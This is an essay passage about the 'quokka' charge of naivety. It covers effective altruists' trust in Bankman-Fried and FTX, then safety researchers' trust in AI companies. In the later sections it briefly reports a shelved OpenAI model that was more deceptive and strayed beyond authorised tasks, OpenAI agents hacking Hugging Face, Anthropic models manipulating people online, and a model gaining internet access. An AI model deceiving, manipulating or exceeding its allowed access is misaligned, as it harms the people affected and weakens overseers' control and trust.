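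So innocence can't explain how the whole community behaved, but it may explain how some of its leaders did. MacAskill wrote that he had been too unwilling to consider that someone might be deceiving him, and too quick to assume that anyone who seemed to be "part of the EA team" was honest. His account of himself is very close to the thread's description of a quokka.

People disagree about what the warnings were. In MacAskill's account, those who had left said Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed badly and wouldn't accept a lower return, and they expected Alameda to fail. TIME's sources said they had also raised his dishonesty. A commenter asked MacAskill to explain the difference, but he didn't answer in that thread. Another commenter said the quarrel had been about hiding a misplaced $4 million from investors. Ben West, one of those who left, checked the agenda for the resignation meeting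 and found no mention of it. West's own complaint was that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings.

The difference matters because FTX became hugely profitable, which was good evidence that Bankman-Fried could run a business but no evidence that he was honest. Yet its success seems to have discredited complaints about his honesty as well as his competence. One former employee said that by 2022 they had "conceded epistemic defeat", since their predictions of disaster had failed and Bankman-Fried had made billions. Another, who had left with perhaps the most animosity towards him, had started trading on FTX.

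A simpler explanation is that people had reason to ignore the warnings because Bankman-Fried was paying for their work. Organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million from the Future Fund, and a former colleague of his told TIME that the movement's attitude was "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist". An early Alameda employee kept quiet for fear of losing future EA jobs. One commenter under MacAskill's reflections saw no significance in former critics later working with FTX, since everyone's salary depended on getting along with it.

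This account works better for 2022 than for 2018. When MacAskill first heard the warnings, Alameda had been losing money and the people warning him thought it would collapse, so there was no large fortune to protect. Greed also can't easily explain why some of Bankman-Fried's former critics kept a significant part of their own wealth on his exchange, because people who thought he was a thief wouldn't have left their savings with him, even if their salaries gave them a reason to keep quiet.

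There is better evidence that people each knew part of the story and never combined what they knew. Jonas V, a commenter, estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10 percent chance per year of losing customers' money. He had also heard that it was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own token. He told one person all this, and that person later forgot most of it. He also approached EA's community health team, which was short of staff. He thought much of this may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. Even Jonas V was worried about hackers and bad investments rather than fraud. He cut his estimate to 5 percent in March 2022 and later lost some of his savings.

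Some of this reached EA's leaders. A member of a Slack channel for them warned, in a message that the New Yorker published and another commenter quoted, that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get much worse. The writer called this "a major PR vulnerability" and assumed that somebody was already working on it. The message treated possible dishonesty as a publicity problem, which is a different failure from never imagining it.

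None of the early staff predicted the fraud itself. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee pointed out that people who left before FTX existed couldn't have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. Poor governance explains the crime better than anything the 2018 group could have seen. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* quotes John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, as saying he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". MacAskill had heard misgivings about Bankman-Fried but none about his three accomplices. People who knew Singh described him as kind, thoughtful and honest, and whether they were right would have mattered much less if FTX had had proper controls.

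### Was it EA's fault?

Yudkowsky answered that FTX was to blame for its own actions. He told effective altruists that they were exaggerating their importance, and pointed out that FTX had spent more on naming rights for an e-sports team ($210 million) than it had given to EA in total. That comparison shows what Bankman-Fried cared about, but it leaves out EA's help to him. TIME's sources said that without EA donors, Alameda would have needed months to raise anything like its first capital, and on worse terms.

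Ryan Carey, replying under MacAskill's post, blamed EA for supplying staff, money, good publicity and a version of its ideology. He asked why a movement with about a millionth of the world's population had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure depends almost entirely on one case, which is too few to give a reliable crime rate. Carey's point about what EA supplied is stronger. Even if Yudkowsky is right about who deserves the blame, EA's leaders may have made the fraud easier.

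### What EA changed

Todd proposed that effective altruists adopt the working assumption that more than 1 percent of them were dangerous, by which he meant ambitious and also reckless, deceptive or willing to break important norms. He had previously treated members as more trustworthy than average and now proposed to stop. He still wanted people to cooperate by default, but with proper boards, basic accounting and a greater willingness to share small doubts about someone's character.

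Todd's advice about boards and accounts is more useful than his estimate of how many people are dangerous. If the figure were exactly 1 percent and FTX had picked its four conspirators at random, the chance that all four were dangerous would be one in a hundred million. They weren't picked at random, but it is still more likely that some fairly ordinary people went along with a bad scheme than that all four were dangerous.

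In February 2021, before FTX collapsed, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it had hired one outside firm to check anyone giving more than $20,000 a year and another to trace cryptocurrency donations. It did this after an earlier crypto billionaire who gave to EA had got into legal trouble. Such checks are of little use if the most important information is already circulating among friends and nobody is responsible for collecting it.

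Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. In *EV updates*, Robinson announced a $26.8 million settlement over FTX and a plan to decentralise the group. MacAskill decided to stay off boards for a while because he had found that his roles as trustee, adviser to the Future Fund and public face of EA interfered with one another. The community health team took on "special projects" and work on the quality of the community's reasoning, though Carey worried that a wider brief would make it worse at spotting catastrophes. In 2024 the anonymous essay on EA's indirect role still called for a broader review of how the movement had contributed to the crime, which the Mintz inquiry had not provided.

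That inquiry also delayed some of the discussion it should have helped. MacAskill had a post ready by March 2023, but the investigators feared that it would influence other witnesses, and he believed the investigators might resign if he published it. He published his account in April 2024, and in it he advised effective altruists to follow ordinary rules more strictly than other people do, like a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour where everyone else does 35. Jonas V replied that most of them had been driving perfectly well, but that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60 and the people who noticed hadn't stopped him.

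## Trust in the AI companies

In 2024 a member of LessWrong used the quokka meme to criticize people who try to make AI safe from inside the companies that build it. Commenting on a post about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the member called the community's "inside game" strategy "genuinely embarrassing" and added, "Quokkas gonna quokka but this is ridiculous." Another reader compared Altman's talk of safety to Bankman-Fried assuring Congress that FTX was all about protecting consumers.

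### Altman's chip plan

*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) contrasted Altman's latest plan with his February 2023 explanation of why OpenAI was hurrying to build a technology it thought might wipe out humanity. He wanted a slow "takeoff", a gradual progression from human-level AI to far more capable AI, because that would leave time to find and fix safety problems. He thought an early start made this more likely, since there would be "less of a compute overhang". Computing power gets cheaper every year. If researchers learned to build human-level AI while chips were scarce, each further step would have to wait for more hardware, whereas if chips were already cheap and plentiful, they could scale it up at once.

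The Wall Street Journal then reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more chips. According to the post, he was unlikely to get it, but even 1 percent would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would end the scarcity that was supposed to keep progress gradual.

Some commenters defended Altman. One, who worked on AI chips, argued that the danger comes from powerful chips sitting idle, and that if every new chip is used immediately, developers see the effects gradually and nothing happens suddenly. Another replied that a good way to avoid stockpiling chips is not to make them. The post's author later said that it had "unfortunately for the rest of us, aged quite well", because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

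The chip plan is still weak evidence that Altman lied. He may have changed his mind, and the post invited him to say so. People who weren't selling chips also believed in the overhang. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano using it to defend his own work. The essay complains that safety-minded people used the argument to justify speeding up almost every ingredient of AI progress, each assuming that some other bottleneck would still limit it.

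The quokka comment baffled readers. One downvoted it as incomprehensible, and another had seen the word only once before, in an unexplained meme on Twitter. A third explained, "without endorsing anything", that rationalists supposedly cannot imagine the AI companies lying to them. The other comments showed little trust in the companies either. One said that Altman was paying lip service to safety and that "nobody should be surprised by it". The quokka image doesn't seem to have caught on in this debate. None of the critics of AI companies quoted below uses it, though some make a similar complaint.

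### The case for working with the companies

Scott Alexander set out the case for the inside strategy in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). He admitted the arrangement looked odd, as if Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Safety advocates had helped create the leading companies. Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety researchers founded, had just raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

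Alexander worried mainly about a race between AI companies. He thought a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would rather get superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, dates he said he had made up.

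He listed the benefits of the alliance under the heading "Cooperate / Defect?", a reference to the prisoner's dilemma. The companies funded safety teams, which did good work, and gave those teams access to the latest models. AI researchers, whom the safety movement needed to recruit, were not yet hostile to it. The companies might also agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or help draft regulation. He called the argument for betraying the companies "pretty slim, actually".

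This argument depends on how much OpenAI's care and extra research would each reduce the risk. As an invented example, suppose that with the knowledge available in 2040, Facebook would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI, being more careful, would have a 20 percent chance. If four more years of research would cut Facebook's risk only to 25 percent, Alexander is right. If it would cut the risk to 15 percent, delay is safer. But if OpenAI only pretends to be more careful, its risk is also 30 percent, and delay is safer as long as the extra research helps at all.

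Alexander didn't assume that the companies would stay careful. He wrote that it was "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic turned into the kind of company it was meant to guard against, and he wasn't sure that DeepMind's founding ideals still had any influence. But he took the companies' goodwill at face value when he wrote that they funded safety teams because they "like AI safety".

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objected that people who dismissed international coordination as hopelessly ambitious had spent 15 years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. She also disliked calling campaigns for slower AI progress "defection", which she compared to describing every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner". She argued that AI researchers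 might retaliate against campaigners, and that this was a reason for caution but didn't make the campaign a betrayal.

The charge that the inside strategy is naive holds only if the companies' safety promises are insincere or unlikely to last, safety-minded employees cannot tell that they are, and those employees help the companies more than they restrain them.

### Do the promises hold?

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people and pledged the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI later said it had meant the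 20 percent for safety work across the company, which is hard to reconcile with the original announcement.

Anthropic once promised to stop developing its models if it couldn't control the risks. It has since removed that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). A company can make a promise sincerely and withdraw it openly once it becomes expensive, so an employee who joined because of the promise can be let down without having been lied to.

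Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research is a harder case. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR, which independently evaluates the dangers of AI systems, said in a November review that the report had understated the acceleration. Using internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change.

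The two figures measure different things, so METR's estimate does not prove the August statement false. But in May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised the same part of Anthropic's February report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Repeating a mistake after a warning is worse than making it once, though it falls short of deceit. METR could also find the understatement only because Anthropic let it see the data. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had disclosed alarming facts it didn't have to. He thought the August report mildly reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

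There is also good evidence that the companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision was partly in OpenAI's own interest, since customers don't want a model like that either, but a company that only pretended to care about safety could have kept the results quiet and released it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

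The pauses in training are more ambiguous. They followed a summer in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This broke no promise, since the pause covered only some kinds of training, but anyone who took "pause" to mean that OpenAI had stopped training was wrong. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

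Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried, because it sets them back against their competitors, but it does very little to make anyone safer.

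### Can safety staff tell?

Employees who stay at these companies seem to know what they are part of. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on building models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation note, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

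Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of this while keeping their jobs. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither man seems to have been fooled by soothing company statements. If anything, Coxon accused executives of misleading the public, by sounding sensible in the press while admitting their fear in private.

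Coxon described his colleagues' mood as "almost resignation" in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview with Booth (2026). They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. This may be a mistake, but it isn't the naive trust that the meme attributes to rationalists.

The charge fits earlier years better. *What just happened?* says the alignment community gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for many years because of its "charitability/mistake theory norms". It says these norms stopped people from establishing who was reasoning in bad faith or "just straightforwardly lying", which is close to Zero HP Lovecraft's charge about deceit. But the essay gives equal weight to "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". Its author discovered that he had once strongly downvoted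 a post critical of the AI companies, and he thinks he did it because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. That fear doesn't fit the meme, in which quokkas get into trouble because they aren't afraid.

People can also fool themselves without being lied to. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admitted to this in an open letter of October 2026. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) recalled "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on doing work he loved. An employee with a fascinating job and valuable shares faces the same temptation, and being more suspicious of Altman would not remove it.

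Employees can't easily know how their leaders will behave when safety becomes very expensive. Samin argues in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's public language attracts rationalists and effective altruists, although it is "very unclear whether they institutionally care". He says that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making AI more capable but would refuse to do the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Those people are relying on their judgement of their leaders' character, a kind of judgement that effective altruists got badly wrong with FTX.

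### Do they restrain the companies or help them?

The most damaging evidence against the inside strategy comes from work that safety researchers did in good faith. Christiano and others at OpenAI developed a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, partly hoping it would make AI do what people want. It also made the models much more useful. *What just happened?* cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred a model trained this way to one more than 100 times larger that had learned from sample answers. Another project, WebGPT, let models look things up on the internet, and its leader defended it as a way to make them more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the AI race.

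Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without his method. Others might well have built something like it soon afterwards. But the essay points out that the most likely competitors were also safety-minded researchers, who were telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway. If several people each go ahead because they expect the others to, none of them can cite the others' behaviour as proof that holding back would have been useless.

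On the other hand, safety staff ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and a company without them might have released the model without learning what was wrong with it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies also signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and Nolan described the later pauses as partly a response to such concerns.

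Bengio admits that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but he doesn't think their work is slowing the race enough. He asks those who put safety first to leave. He has an interest in their leaving, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire them, though he had been warning about the risks for years before he founded it. His advice is strongest for people who mainly make models more capable. If the engineers who run alignment tests all left, the companies could carry on with worse tests.

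David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports) said that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowing down when necessary. Few people were better placed to judge whether OpenAI took its reports seriously. His departure supports Bengio's view of the company, but it also means OpenAI lost a critic who could see its work from the inside.

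### Working with a company you distrust

Someone can distrust a company and still get involved with it. An early advocate of the inside strategy, answering the quokka comment on LessWrong, said that the strategy's point had been to learn "what is going on, how things work". This doesn't require trusting Altman, but people do have to pass on what they learn. For a time OpenAI discouraged that by having departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. After these terms became public in May 2024, it promised not to cancel anyone's shares. Anthropic had used similar secrecy clauses in some severance agreements. Such agreements would help a dishonest employer recruit people whom nobody has warned, like the liar's new partners in the worked example.

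By 2026 people were speaking much more freely. Coxon named both of his former employers, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Benton moved to METR because he thought an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. METR works with companies but doesn't take their word for things, and its November assessment of Anthropic contradicted the company's own report. Its work still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, although METR, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell a model.
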